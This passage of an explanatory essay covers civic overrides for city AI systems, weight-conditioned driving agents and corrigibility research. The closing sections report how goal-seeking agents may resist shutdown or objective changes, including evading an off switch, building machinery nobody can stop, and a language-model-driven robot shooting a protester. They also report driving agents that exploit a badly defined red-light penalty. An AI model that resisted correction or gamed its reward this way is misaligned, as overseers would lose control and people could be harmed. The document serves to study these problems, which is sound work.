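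Whether the fallback saves time overall depends on how many people walk. The average pedestrian wait fell by 48.2 seconds, from 102.8 to 54.6, while each vehicle lost 6.0 seconds. At 1.3 people per car, that is a loss of 7.8 person-seconds per car, so there is a net saving if at least one person crosses on foot for every six cars. This calculation leaves out bus passengers, who would probably gain from more regular service.

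The median wait under the override was almost 56 seconds, which is puzzling because somebody who arrives at a random moment during a 60-second red light waits 30 seconds on average. The simulation may have added up waits at several crossings, or counted time before the fallback took over.

The simulations use only synthetic data, and they have no confidence intervals because each gives the same result every time it runs with the same settings. They compare two controllers but don't test the procedure for switching between them, so they don't model people filing requests, officials hesitating or boards failing to reach a quorum. Mushkani leaves field trials to future work, and none seems to have followed.

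### A guarantee that fails

Mushkani also offers a lemma, a small mathematical result, about the fallback. If the fallback keeps the disparity ratio at or below a limit $\tau$ in every time step, the lemma states that the ratio for the whole period will be at or below $\tau$ too. This is false when the groups' shares of demand change, as two hours are enough to show:

| | Group's demand | Group's loss | Others' demand | Others' loss |
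|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour one | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Hour two | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 100 | 10 |

In the first hour, the group and the others each lose half of what they want, and in the second hour neither loses anything. Over both hours, though, the group loses 40 percent and the others 10 percent, a ratio of 4.

The proof goes wrong when it adds up the hourly limits. Each limit compares two fractions, and adding fractions is not the same as dividing total losses by total demand.

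The proof does work if the group always demands the same multiple $k$ of what the others demand. The limit in each hour $t$ is then

$$h_t(g) \le \tau k\, h_t(r)$$

Adding this up over all the hours shows that the group's total loss is at most $\tau k$ times the others'. The group's total demand is exactly $k$ times theirs, so its loss per unit of demand is at most $\tau$ times theirs.

If $k$ varies, the same steps guarantee only $\tau$ times the ratio of the highest $k$ to the lowest. If the highest is 10 percent above the lowest, a limit of 1.2 loosens to 1.32, which a city could accept. In the two-hour example, $k$ falls from 4 to a quarter, so the guarantee is 16 times looser.

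In that example, the city could not have met a limit of 1.2 by sharing the cuts in hour one differently. Even if it had cut off the others completely in that hour, they would have lost 20 units and the group would have lost 30, a ratio of 1.5 over the two hours. To lower the ratio further, the city would have had to cut the others' power in hour two, when there was no shortage.

Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, had already described the same problem in lending. Their imaginary bank first rejects one blue applicant and 100 red ones, then accepts 100 blue applicants and one red one. The approval rates are equal each time, but overall the bank accepts 100 of 101 blue applicants and one of 101 red ones. They recommend adding up each group's approvals and applications before calculating its approval rate. The survey *Long-Term Fairness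 Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) repeats their warning that shifts in demand can create "a false sense of fairness".

For electricity, it is less obvious which calculation is fair. In the two-hour example, everybody lost half their power during the shortage, and the group happened to need most of its power then. But some people regularly need electricity when it is scarce, such as households with electric heating on winter evenings. An hourly limit would never reveal that they bear most of the cuts, so a city should track both ratios.

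The simulated ratio of 0.69 does not depend on the lemma, because it comes from the whole day's totals. But a city that used the lemma to choose its hourly limit could exceed its daily limit without exceeding the hourly limit in any hour.

### The deliberative audit

Mushkani wants community organisations to help choose the monitors, thresholds and fallbacks before a system starts, through what he calls a deliberative audit.

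City staff and the organisations first agree on which services need protection, such as clinics, lifts and bus lines. They replay past data on a map to see who would have been harmed. The new controller then runs in "shadow mode", where it makes decisions but does not carry them out, so that staff can check the monitors. The participants also talk through a practice incident, including who would call whom. A city official then approves or rejects the system and publishes the reasons.

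A worksheet records the evidence for each threshold, any dissent, and whether the system oscillated in the trial. After an override, another worksheet records what triggered it, whom it affected, and what the operator will change. This review looks for causes without assigning blame, which should make engineers more willing to report their own mistakes.

Mushkani tried parts of the audit with city staff and leaders of organisations representing older people, disabled people and tenants in subsidised housing. They helped define the monitors and rehearsed incidents using invented maps and data, but did not endorse any of the thresholds. It is encouraging that the participants could work through the exercises, but the paper does not compare decisions made with and without the audit, so it doesn't show that a city would choose better thresholds by using it.

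In later research in Montréal, described in the doctoral thesis *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), two small groups of 12 and 28 people judged photographs of streets. They agreed more about some visible qualities than about whether a street was inclusive. Discussion brought them closer on some criteria but did not remove the disagreement. A civic board could therefore probably agree on a maximum wait at a crossing more easily than on a measure of whether a street feels welcoming.

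*Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) also proposes standing groups of residents to oversee software that scores streets or generates pictures for planners. These groups could recommend a pause but not impose one, so they would have less power than the 2025 board. The earlier algorithm did not specify what a city must do before it restarts a suspended system, and the paper adds a form that lists these requirements. It does not establish whether cities would use their power to pause a system.

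### Contesting a camera car

Amsterdam already lets people challenge some automated decisions. Its camera cars photograph the number plates of parked cars, and software checks whether parking has been paid for. If it appears unpaid, an inspector looks at four photographs for an innocent explanation, such as unloading, and sends a colleague to check if in doubt. An owner who is fined can see the photographs online and appeal within six weeks. A successful appeal cancels the fine but does not change the system.

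For *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), Alfrink, Keller and colleagues made a two-minute video exploring how residents might change the system itself. In it, an imaginary version of the car finds rubbish and sends collectors to it. Some residents feel watched. The software also mistakes other objects for rubbish, and its predictions become outdated. The residents get an explanation, contact the city, discuss the problem with an official and receive a decision. As a result, the city explains the car's purpose on its bodywork, discards personal data, has a person check the images and retrains the software.

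This process is slower than an override, but its results last. The two would work well together because an override would stop the harm while residents and officials argue about a permanent change.

The researchers showed the video to 17 Amsterdam civil servants who work with AI. Several worried about "reporting inequality", where people in richer neighbourhoods report more stray rubbish and get better service. A pilot that detected rubbish by camera was partly meant to correct this. If the city changed the software whenever somebody objected, the same people could regain their advantage. Mushkani's monitors reduce this problem because they measure harm whether or not anyone complains, but confident and well-organised residents could still dominate the board that sets the thresholds.

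The civil servants also said that when a new city government changed policies after an election, Amsterdam had no routine procedure for updating software that still applied the old ones. Alfrink and colleagues want the city to look for patterns in individual appeals and use them to correct both the software and the policy behind it.

That takes staff, and one interviewee compared the likely workload to that of freedom of information requests, where the city was two years behind. A 72-hour pause is not much use to a resident whose request has waited months. These are the views of officials in one city about a fictional system. The researchers did not interview residents, who might have been less patient with the city's difficulties.

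### Boards that can only advise

No city seems to have given residents the power to suspend a running system. In *The Berkeley Rule*, Bartlett and Tregub (2026) asked their fellow council members in Berkeley, California, to endorse ten principles for AI, starting with "Put Residents First". Their resolution encourages city staff and commissions to consider the principles, which is far weaker than letting residents stop a system.

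Neighbouring Oakland has a standing Privacy Advisory Commission. In October 2025 it voted 4–2 against a police plan for cameras that read number plates. Piedmont Exedra reported that the city council voted 7–1 in December to approve the two-year contract for 290 cameras anyway. The council added five independent audits and further limits on sharing data. The commission's objections may have helped secure those safeguards, but it could not delay the contract.

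The closest test of a residents' board comes from Amsterdam, where the city developed software called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The software did not control a physical system, but a standing council of up to 15 residents and representatives of interest groups advised the city on it. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop because the software threatened applicants' rights and added little. The council's advice was not binding, and according to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the developers removed potentially discriminatory variables and ran a pilot from April to August 2023.

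The software processed nearly 1,600 real applications. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the software flagged more people than intended, was no better than caseworkers at finding the right ones, and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. The city's account is more favourable, with fewer false alarms than under the old method and an inconclusive test for bias. According to both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination. The elected official in charge ended the project in November 2023, 20 months after the residents had asked him to, and the city abolished their council soon afterwards.

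Mushkani's audit might not have prevented the pilot, because a city official makes the final decision and could have recorded the residents' objection as dissent. A civic board could have suspended the software once a monitor showed bias, but only if the city had already tested a fallback. Amsterdam's fallback was to return to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate, and the city's own analysis had found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

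## Driving agents trained to accept new weights

A suspended controller has the same weights when a city restarts it. An engineer can edit the weights of a conventional planner, because the program searches for the best plan afresh each time it runs. A controller that learned its behaviour in training is harder to change. The weights shaped what it learned, but the finished program may not contain an editable number for, say, pedestrians' time. Researchers avoid this problem by giving the program its weights as an input from the start of training, so that it learns to behave under many different ones.

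### How the training works

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. At each step it receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action, such as braking. The simulator returns a reward, a number that is higher when things go well. The agent picks an action in each state using a rule called its policy, which in most recent driving research is a neural network. Training adjusts the network to maximize the agent's total reward over time, with later rewards counting slightly less than immediate ones.

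If the agent has several aims, the designer can define a reward for each and add them up using weights:

$$r = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(s,a) = w_1 r_1(s,a) + \dots + w_n r_n(s,a)$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ is the action, and each $r_i$ is the reward for one aim. An ordinary policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. It does not take the weights as an input, so an engineer who wants to change them has to retrain the agent.

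A conditioned policy, $\pi(a\mid s,\mathbf{w})$, receives the weights along with the state. Its training repeats a loop:

1. The program draws a set of weights at random for one practice drive.
2. The agent drives with those weights among its inputs.
3. After each action, the simulator calculates the separate rewards and combines them using the same weights.
4. The program adjusts the network so that actions that led to more combined reward become more likely in similar states and under similar weights.
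5. The program draws new weights and starts again.

The network is trained on a wide range of weights, from cautious to reckless. People can then enter new weights, and its driving changes immediately without further training. The traffic-signal program that accepts any bus weight from 0 to 1 uses the same idea.

*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) describes an early agent of this kind, which drove a cart, dug up two kinds of ore and sold them at its base. The weights were the prices of the ores and the cost of fuel, and they changed while the agent was still learning. For every action, a neural network predicted how much of each ore the agent would sell and how much fuel it would burn, and the agent usually took the action with the best weighted total.

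An agent trained only on the current weights tends to forget what it learned under earlier ones. Abels and colleagues therefore trained the network on each experience under two sets of weights, the current set and a randomly chosen earlier one. They measured regret, which is how far the agent's reward fell short of the best possible. When the weights drifted constantly, average regret was 0.222, compared with 0.398 for an agent that did not receive the weights as an input. When the weights jumped occasionally, training on the current weights alone gave a regret of 0.347, which was worse than the 0.324 for the agent without that input. Training on earlier weights as well reduced regret to 0.253.

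### Apple's simulated traffic

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple applied conditioning to city driving in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). They built a simulator called GIGAFLOW, in which a single network controls all the traffic and improves by interacting with copies of itself, a method called self-play. Each simulated world held up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, and 38,400 worlds ran at once. The agents covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight graphics processors. The researchers estimated the cost at less than $5 per million kilometres, which puts the whole run under $8,000.

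Most driving is uneventful, and the network learns almost nothing from it. The program therefore discarded about 80 percent of the experience and kept the moments when an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected.

Each agent received its own weights but not its neighbours', so it could recognise a reckless driver only from how that driver moved. The researchers count 12 adjustable settings in the reward. The table gives six of them, with the values the researchers later used for safe driving. For comparison, an agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal.

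| Setting | Range in training | Safe driving |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a collision | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Penalty for leaving the road | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Penalty for running a red light | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Penalty for harsh acceleration or jerks | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Preferred offset from the lane centre | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 |
| Distance at which a goal counts as reached | 2 to 12 m | 10 m |

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the effects of the settings by drawing 200 random combinations, having each drive the same scenarios, and grouping the resulting paths. The preferred offset explained the most variation, because an agent set to keep right would choose the left lane to stay away from the kerb. An agent with little weight on comfort took sharper turns, and one with little weight on following the lane's direction would make a U-turn to reach a goal behind it. Lowering the red-light penalty made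 the policy more likely to run red lights. The collision penalty was not among the six most influential settings, presumably because few of these drives came close to a crash.

The researchers then tested the policy on three benchmarks without any further training:

| Benchmark | GIGAFLOW | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA (hand-designed routes in a simulator) | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan (recorded city traffic) | 93.8 | 92.2 |
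| Waymax (recorded city traffic) | 99.2 | 94.3 |

Each earlier system was built or trained for its own benchmark, so it is impressive that one policy beat them all. Waymax has no overall score, so the researchers devised the one in the table. They also decided themselves which crashes were the policy's fault. They blamed it for five of the 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios and published videos so others could check.

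In a separate test, with 50 cars per world all on the safe setting, an agent averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. The comparison favours the software because its agents did not have to recognise anything through a camera and encountered only copies of themselves on the same safe setting. The test also covered only one combination of weights. A company that let passengers change the weights would need to measure the distance between incidents for every combination they could choose.

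### Driving styles and spoken requests

A smaller project used weights that a passenger might want to change. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) trained a simulated car to accept weights for speed, comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness. They kept a fixed weight on a further reward for staying on the route and avoiding collisions, speeding and lane violations.

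The car responded to the weights as intended. On a right turn, it reached about 4.1 metres per second with all the adjustable weight on speed and averaged around 2 with all of it on comfort. Its sideways acceleration peaked at 4.2 m/s² in the aggressive setting and 0.9 in the comfortable one. But it did not drive well in any style. It completed 57 percent of its routes on average and scored 42 out of 100 for driving overall, in a test that ignored traffic lights.

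Truck operators might want different weights. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) describes policies that trade off safety, time and energy on a simulated highway. The weight on safety is adjustable too, which seems unwise outside a simulator, since a haulage company could save fuel or time by accepting more crashes.

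Most passengers would rather speak than set four numbers. Several recent systems combine a language model with a driving model, so that a person can ask for a turn or a gentler ride. *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that passengers' instructions measurably changed the planned path, though the effect depended on their phrasing and clarity. In *Drive My Way* (2026), people watched clips of a car told to drive conservatively, neutrally or aggressively, and rated its driving closer to the requested style than that of two earlier systems. But the raters knew which style had been requested, which may have made them generous.

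*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, which puts a model in the same scene twice with conflicting instructions, such as turning left and going straight. Both actions are safe and possible, and the model completes the pair only if it follows both instructions. A model that always turns left would follow half of these instructions but never complete a pair. In 93.2 percent of the successful drives by the main systems tested in CARLA, the model failed when given the other instruction. In scenes reconstructed from real roads, a model called Alpamayo 1.5 scored 100 for safety and 97 for driving but completed no pairs.

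A passenger who asks for a left turn and gets one can't tell whether the request made the car turn. The training data may be part of the problem. According to *Instructions Before Actions* (2026), most datasets pair a drive with a description that somebody wrote after seeing it, whereas passengers speak before the car acts.

### Too far, or to no effect

The GIGAFLOW network was trained only with collision penalties from 0 to 3. If somebody enters 30, hoping for a car ten times as careful, the car might drive more carefully, stay still, or behave exactly as it does at 3, and nobody can know which without testing. The obvious remedy is to limit the setting to the range used in training.

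Some combinations of weights inside the range are rare too. If the program drew the weights independently, only about one agent in 1,000 had penalties in the top tenth of their ranges for all three of collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. Such agents would still have driven about 1.6 million of the 1.6 billion kilometres of training, but in a smaller project they would have driven far less.

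Changing the weights in the middle of a trip is also new to an agent that kept the same ones throughout each practice drive. This probably matters little for GIGAFLOW, whose network has no memory and chooses each action from its current inputs alone. Keeping the weights fixed during each drive also gave the agents no chance to learn to resist a change, which is a worry with agents that can foresee one.

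Even within the tested range, doubling a weight rarely doubles its effect, as a rough calculation for GIGAFLOW's red lights shows. The agent acts every 0.3 seconds in training, and each step of delay multiplies a future reward by 0.999. Waiting 10 seconds for a green light therefore reduces the value of a 1-point goal to about 0.97, a loss of 0.03 points. If we ignore the smaller rewards and the danger of a crash, running the light increases the agent's total reward only if the penalty is below 0.03. Lowering the penalty from 1 to 0.1 should therefore change nothing, but lowering it from 0.05 to 0.01 should produce a car that runs red lights.

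The threshold also depends on how long the lights stay red. An agent waiting at a two-minute red light would lose 0.33 points, so agents with a penalty of 0.3 would learn not to wait. For this reason, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues kept red lights to 10 seconds or less in training. They found that the trained policy also waited at much longer red lights.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) measured such effects directly in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained similar but much smaller policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to put one in a real car. Agents with a very low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but raising the penalty above 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, made no further difference.

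In 49 percent of collisions, one of the vehicles had a collision weight below 0.1, although just under a fifth of all pairs would include such a vehicle by chance. The other vehicle's weight made little difference, so a passenger who turns caution up to the maximum is still at risk from nearby cars whose passengers have turned it down.

Changing a weight also can't fix a badly defined reward. In the Tartu simulator, a red light is a coloured line across the lane that enters the intersection, and agents receive a penalty for crossing it. Some agents used the oncoming lane to drive around the line. Sisask and colleagues attribute about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected to this manoeuvre. The red-light weight was already at its maximum, and raising it further would not have helped, because the manoeuvre incurred no penalty for the weight to multiply.

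### Compromises that no weights can select

Adding up weighted rewards has a limit that more training cannot remove. Suppose a bus carries two passengers, Anna and Ben, and software gives each of three routes one score for how well it serves Anna and another for how well it serves Ben.

| Route | Anna | Ben | Score with weight $w$ on Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's | 10 | 0 | $10w$ |
| Ben's | 0 | 10 | $10(1-w)$ |
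| Shared | 4 | 4 | $4$ |

Anna's route scores at least 5 if $w$ is at least 0.5, and Ben's route scores more than 5 if $w$ is lower. The shared route always scores 4, so it never wins, whatever weights the operator picks. If it gave each passenger 6 points, it would win for any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

This isn't always a fault. If the bus made the same trip every day, alternating between Anna's route and Ben's would give each of them an average of 5, which is better than the 4 they would get from the shared route. But if a score of 0 means missing an exam, many people would choose the shared route despite its lower average. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum cannot express what every user wants. An operator who uses one should at least know that some reasonable compromises can't be reached with any choice of weights.

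The same arithmetic makes behaviour change abruptly. As $w$ passes 0.5, the bus switches from Ben's route to Anna's, with no intermediate route. The mining cart behaves similarly because its range of prices divides into seven regions, each with one best strategy. The best strategy changes only when prices cross a border between regions, where even a tiny change can make the cart switch to the other ore.

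### Ranking rules instead of weighing them

One alternative is to rank the aims. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used on self-driving cars at nuTonomy, then part of the car-parts maker Aptiv. Each rule gives a planned path a score for how badly it breaks that rule, with 0 for full compliance. A rulebook ranks the rules. If every rule ranks above or below every other, the planner compares two paths on the top rule and moves to a lower rule only if they tie on every rule above it.

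In one experiment, a car had to get past a stationary vehicle. It crossed the lane boundary when "leave enough room" ranked above "stay in your lane". When the order was reversed, it stayed in its lane and passed closer to the vehicle. The planner searches for a path under whatever ranking it has, so nobody needed to retrain anything or decide how many centimetres of room a lane violation is worth.

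In another experiment, the ranking of rules determined which of two vehicles a car hit. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when the vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the oncoming lane, both moving slowly towards it. At the braking rate the researchers allowed, it needed almost 13 metres to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the oncoming lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit at a lower speed. When avoiding crashes that were the car's fault ranked above avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there, which reduced the company's blame but made the impact harder. Censi and colleagues argue that rankings like this one should be set by national regulations after public debate, not by engineers.

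Strict ranking has the opposite weakness to a weighted sum, because no gain on a lower rule can make up for even a tiny loss on a higher one. If clearance ranked above distance, a car would drive ten extra kilometres to gain a centimetre of clearance. The nuTonomy rule avoids this by counting clearance only up to a set amount. The method can also combine rules of equal rank in a weighted sum, so it still uses weights, but only between aims that people are willing to trade against each other.

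This kind of cut-off also solves the problem on the bus. Suppose one rule is that Anna should get at least 4 points and the other is that Ben should too. Only the shared route meets both rules, so it is the best choice whichever passenger ranks first.

### A safety check that stays fixed

Designers can also make part of a learned policy's reward impossible to adjust. In GIGAFLOW, the penalty for a collision is the adjustable weight plus 0.1 for every metre per second of speed. At 10 metres per second, even an agent with a weight of 0 loses 1 point for a collision, as much as it gains by reaching a goal. In the Tartu version, the weight multiplies the whole penalty, so an agent with a weight of 0 loses nothing for a crash, a difference that the weights' labels don't show.

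A fixed penalty discourages crashing but doesn't prevent it. A separate program that checks the policy's choices before the vehicle acts on them offers stronger protection. PlusAI (2026), which makes software for driverless trucks, says its learned planner proposes several paths and a layer called Guardrails screens them with collision checks "and other fundamental constraints" before the truck commits to one. If such a planner were adjustable, new weights could change which paths it proposes but not which ones the checks accept.

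The check still has to predict where other vehicles will go, and it catches only what its designers thought to include. The Tartu agents' detour through the oncoming lane would pass a simple collision check whenever that lane was empty, so the check would need its own rule about red lights. It also needs a fallback, such as braking in the lane, for when it rejects every path. A more aggressive setting would probably produce more rejections and so more sudden braking. Engineers should test the check at the most and least aggressive settings, even if they expect most people to choose one in the middle.

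### On real roads

No company seems to have said publicly that people can adjust the reward weights of a learned driving policy in its vehicles. Tesla's driving profiles look similar to the driver, but the company has not explained how its software uses them. PlusAI says self-play helps train its commercial truck software, but that does not mean customers can change the weights. The best-documented case is nuTonomy's use of the older ranked method. Its production code had about 15 rules in 2019, and Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. They cautioned that their description might not match the company's current or future products.

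GIGAFLOW has stayed in simulation. Its agents receive positions and speeds from the simulator, with only simple noise and gaps, while a real car has to work these out from its sensors. Newer simulators are reducing this difference. The one in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) draws simplified images for the agents to drive by, and *Pictura* (2026) does much the same and also gives each agent its own reward weights as an input. Another obstacle is that agents who practise only with each other can develop what *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) calls "effective but alien driving conventions". The paper's remedy is to add a small amount of human driving to the training.

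Sisask and colleagues consider their policies too prone to collisions for the streets of Tartu. In their tests at crosswalks, the car stopped for a waiting pedestrian 39 percent of the time. When someone was already crossing, it drove in front of them 15 percent of the time. The researchers included no reward for giving way to pedestrians, so none of the weights controls it. If the city wanted the car to give way more often, the researchers would have to add such a reward and train the car again.

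## Whether a goal-seeking agent lets people correct it

Unlike the simulated driving agents, an agent that can foresee a change to its weights may have a reason to prevent it.

Suppose a delivery robot's objective is the number of parcels it delivers, and it currently delivers 40 a day. The operator plans to update the objective so that the robot gives way to pedestrians more often, which will cut deliveries to 30. The robot scores every plan by its present objective, including any plan that affects the update. If it could miss the update by staying out of radio range, and still deliver 39 parcels a day, it would score that plan higher than accepting the update. Telling it that the operator prefers the new objective would not help, because the present one counts only parcels.

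Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *Corrigibility* that almost any fixed objective gives an agent an incentive to resist having that objective changed. The same reasoning applies to shutdown. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A delivery robot can't deliver anything while it is off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it has no survival instinct.

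The argument depends on what the agent's objective contains. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that an agent may have several goals, which could include respecting people's wishes. If evading the operator counted against the robot's objective as much as delivering 15 fewer parcels, the robot would accept the update.

### Which city systems this applies to

A system can deliberately resist correction only if it can predict the correction and act to affect it. Most urban machines can do neither. A fixed-time traffic signal follows its plan and has no model of the engineer who might replace it. An adaptive signal predicts queues of cars, but it can only choose green times. A robotaxi may reject a remote assistant's advice, but nothing the companies have published suggests that it does so to protect its objective. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article, similarly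 distinguishes AI from ordinary engineered systems by AI's capacity to model its own stop mechanism and act to defeat it.

A robot planned by a language model might be able to prevent its own shutdown. The model could read a message about a coming shutdown, find the program that would carry it out and, if it has access, edit that program. Language models can already steer robots, at least in simulation. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) had language models steer a simulated delivery robot using its camera images. They did not test shutdown, but in 21 of 30 runs GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the warehouse entrance and then carried on with the delivery. Three newer models never shot anyone.

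| System | Can it predict its own correction? | Can its actions affect the correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time signal | No | No |
| Adaptive signal | No, only traffic | No |
| Robot that keeps learning on the street | Not necessarily, but it can learn where people tend to stop it | Yes, by going elsewhere |
| Robot planned by a language model | Possibly | Yes, if it can reach the software or the person |

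### What a corrigible agent would do

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it meets at least four conditions:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or switch it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports that they are broken.
- It preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes, and creates new agents only if they are corrigible too.

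A delivery robot that halts on command but hides its near misses from the operator would fail the second condition.

Soares and colleagues would rather remove an agent's incentive to deceive or to interfere with the button than penalise it for doing so. Under a penalty, the agent would still gain by influencing its programmers, so it would search for ways of influencing them that the penalty did not cover. They compare adding a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil.

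They consider an agent with a shutdown button and a separate reward for shutting down when somebody presses it. Suppose the delivery robot expects a reward of 20 from the rest of the day's work. If shutting down earns only 5, the robot loses 15 when somebody presses the button, so it has a reason to keep people away from it. If shutting down earns 50, the robot gains 30 and might drive into traffic to get somebody to press the button. If shutting down earns exactly 20, it has no reason to do either. But a large new order could raise the value of the rest of the day's work to 35, and the robot would again have a reason to keep people away from the button.

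### Compensating the agent for a shutdown

Soares and colleagues examine a technique called utility indifference, which recalculates the compensation as the agent's prospects change. It comes from the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, who in *Utility indifference* (2010) imagined a person guarding an AI with a finger on a detonator. He noted that a capable AI could take control of the detonator or the person. An AI indifferent to the outcome would have no reason to do so.

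Let $U_N$ be the agent's normal reward and $U_S$ its reward for shutting down properly. If somebody presses the button, the agent receives $U_S$ plus a correction that depends on its earlier action $a$:

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}, a]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the expected value. If the robot expects 35 from carrying on and 5 from shutting down, the correction is 30, so it expects 35 either way. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent shuts down when somebody presses the button. It also won't give up any normal reward to make a press more or less likely.

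However, they also show that until someone presses the shutdown button, the agent plans as if nobody ever will. In one of their examples, an agent on a building site writes the software that controls the heavy machinery. Suppose the agent loses 1 unit of normal reward by making the machines obey the button, and would lose 1,000 units of shutdown reward if the machines kept running after someone pressed it.

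| | Machines obey the button | Machines ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal reward if nobody presses | 19 | 20 |
| Shutdown reward if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction | 19 | 1,020 |
| Total if somebody presses | 19 | 20 |

The correction cancels the whole penalty, so the agent saves 1 unit of effort by building machines that nobody can stop, which violates the fourth condition.

Their other example is a coin toss that gives the agent a reward of 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If the agent only watches, its expected reward is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the agent's button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected reward given no press would be 10, and the correction would give the agent 10 after a press as well. The agent therefore builds the arm. An agent that could not reach its own button might instead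 do something destructive after learning of a bad outcome, so that a person would press it.

Soares and colleagues conclude that the problem remains open, and that even "shut down" is hard to define. Machinery that halts instantly may endanger people nearby, while dismantling a half-finished structure could take days. Anyone who designs a fallback state for a city system also has to define what shutting down means, though on a smaller scale.

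*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) instead proposes giving an agent the final goal of being shut down, so that if it worked out how to escape human control, it would switch itself off instead of doing harm. As with the reward of 50, however, a robot that cannot reach its own switch has a reason to make people press it. The paper argues that this problem is not so serious.

In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Thorstad explains the method with a grid game in which an agent has two moves to collect coins but can press a button to get three more moves. An ordinary agent presses the button to collect more coins, while one trained by this method chooses at random between a short game and a long one. Thorstad objects that there is no limit to how many coins the trained agent could give up, because it would still choose at random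 however many the longer game offered. By the same logic, a delivery robot with no preference about the length of its working day might be as likely to let its battery run flat as to recharge it.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is trying to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

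Suppose the delivery robot considers a shortcut through a playground. It assigns a probability of 0.6 that the shortcut is worth +10 to the person and 0.4 that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a person who always judges correctly, it takes the shortcut only when the shortcut is good, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Deferring is best by the robot's own objective, so it has no reason to disable the switch.

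People make mistakes, though. If the person judges wrongly with probability $e$, deferring is worth

$$0.6(1-e)(10) + 0.4e(-10) = 6 - 10e$$

The value of deferring is more than 2 only when $e$ is below 0.4. If the person is wrong half the time, it falls to 1, and the robot would do better to ignore them.

More generally, let $p$ be the robot's confidence that the action is good, and suppose it is at least one half. Acting is then worth $20p - 10$ and deferring is worth $10p - 10e$. The robot therefore defers only if $e$, the person's chance of making a mistake, is less than $1 - p$, the robot's estimate of the chance that acting is a mistake.

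| Robot's confidence | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a person who errs 5% of the time | Error rate at which it stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 9.5 | Any error at all |

A robot that is certain of its objective gains nothing, by that objective, from letting a perfect judge switch it off, and it loses something if the judge can make mistakes. This gives it an incentive to disable its off switch. The incentive comes from the robot's certainty, so it is just as strong when the robot is mistaken, which is when the switch is needed most.

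Sometimes the agent is right to ignore the person. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. In their model, people make mistakes less often when more is at stake, which is more realistic than a fixed error rate.

### Criticisms of the game

Making a robot permanently unsure would keep it deferring to people, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that the robot in their model can learn about the person's wishes only from the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn the person's wishes from that source and then decide for itself.

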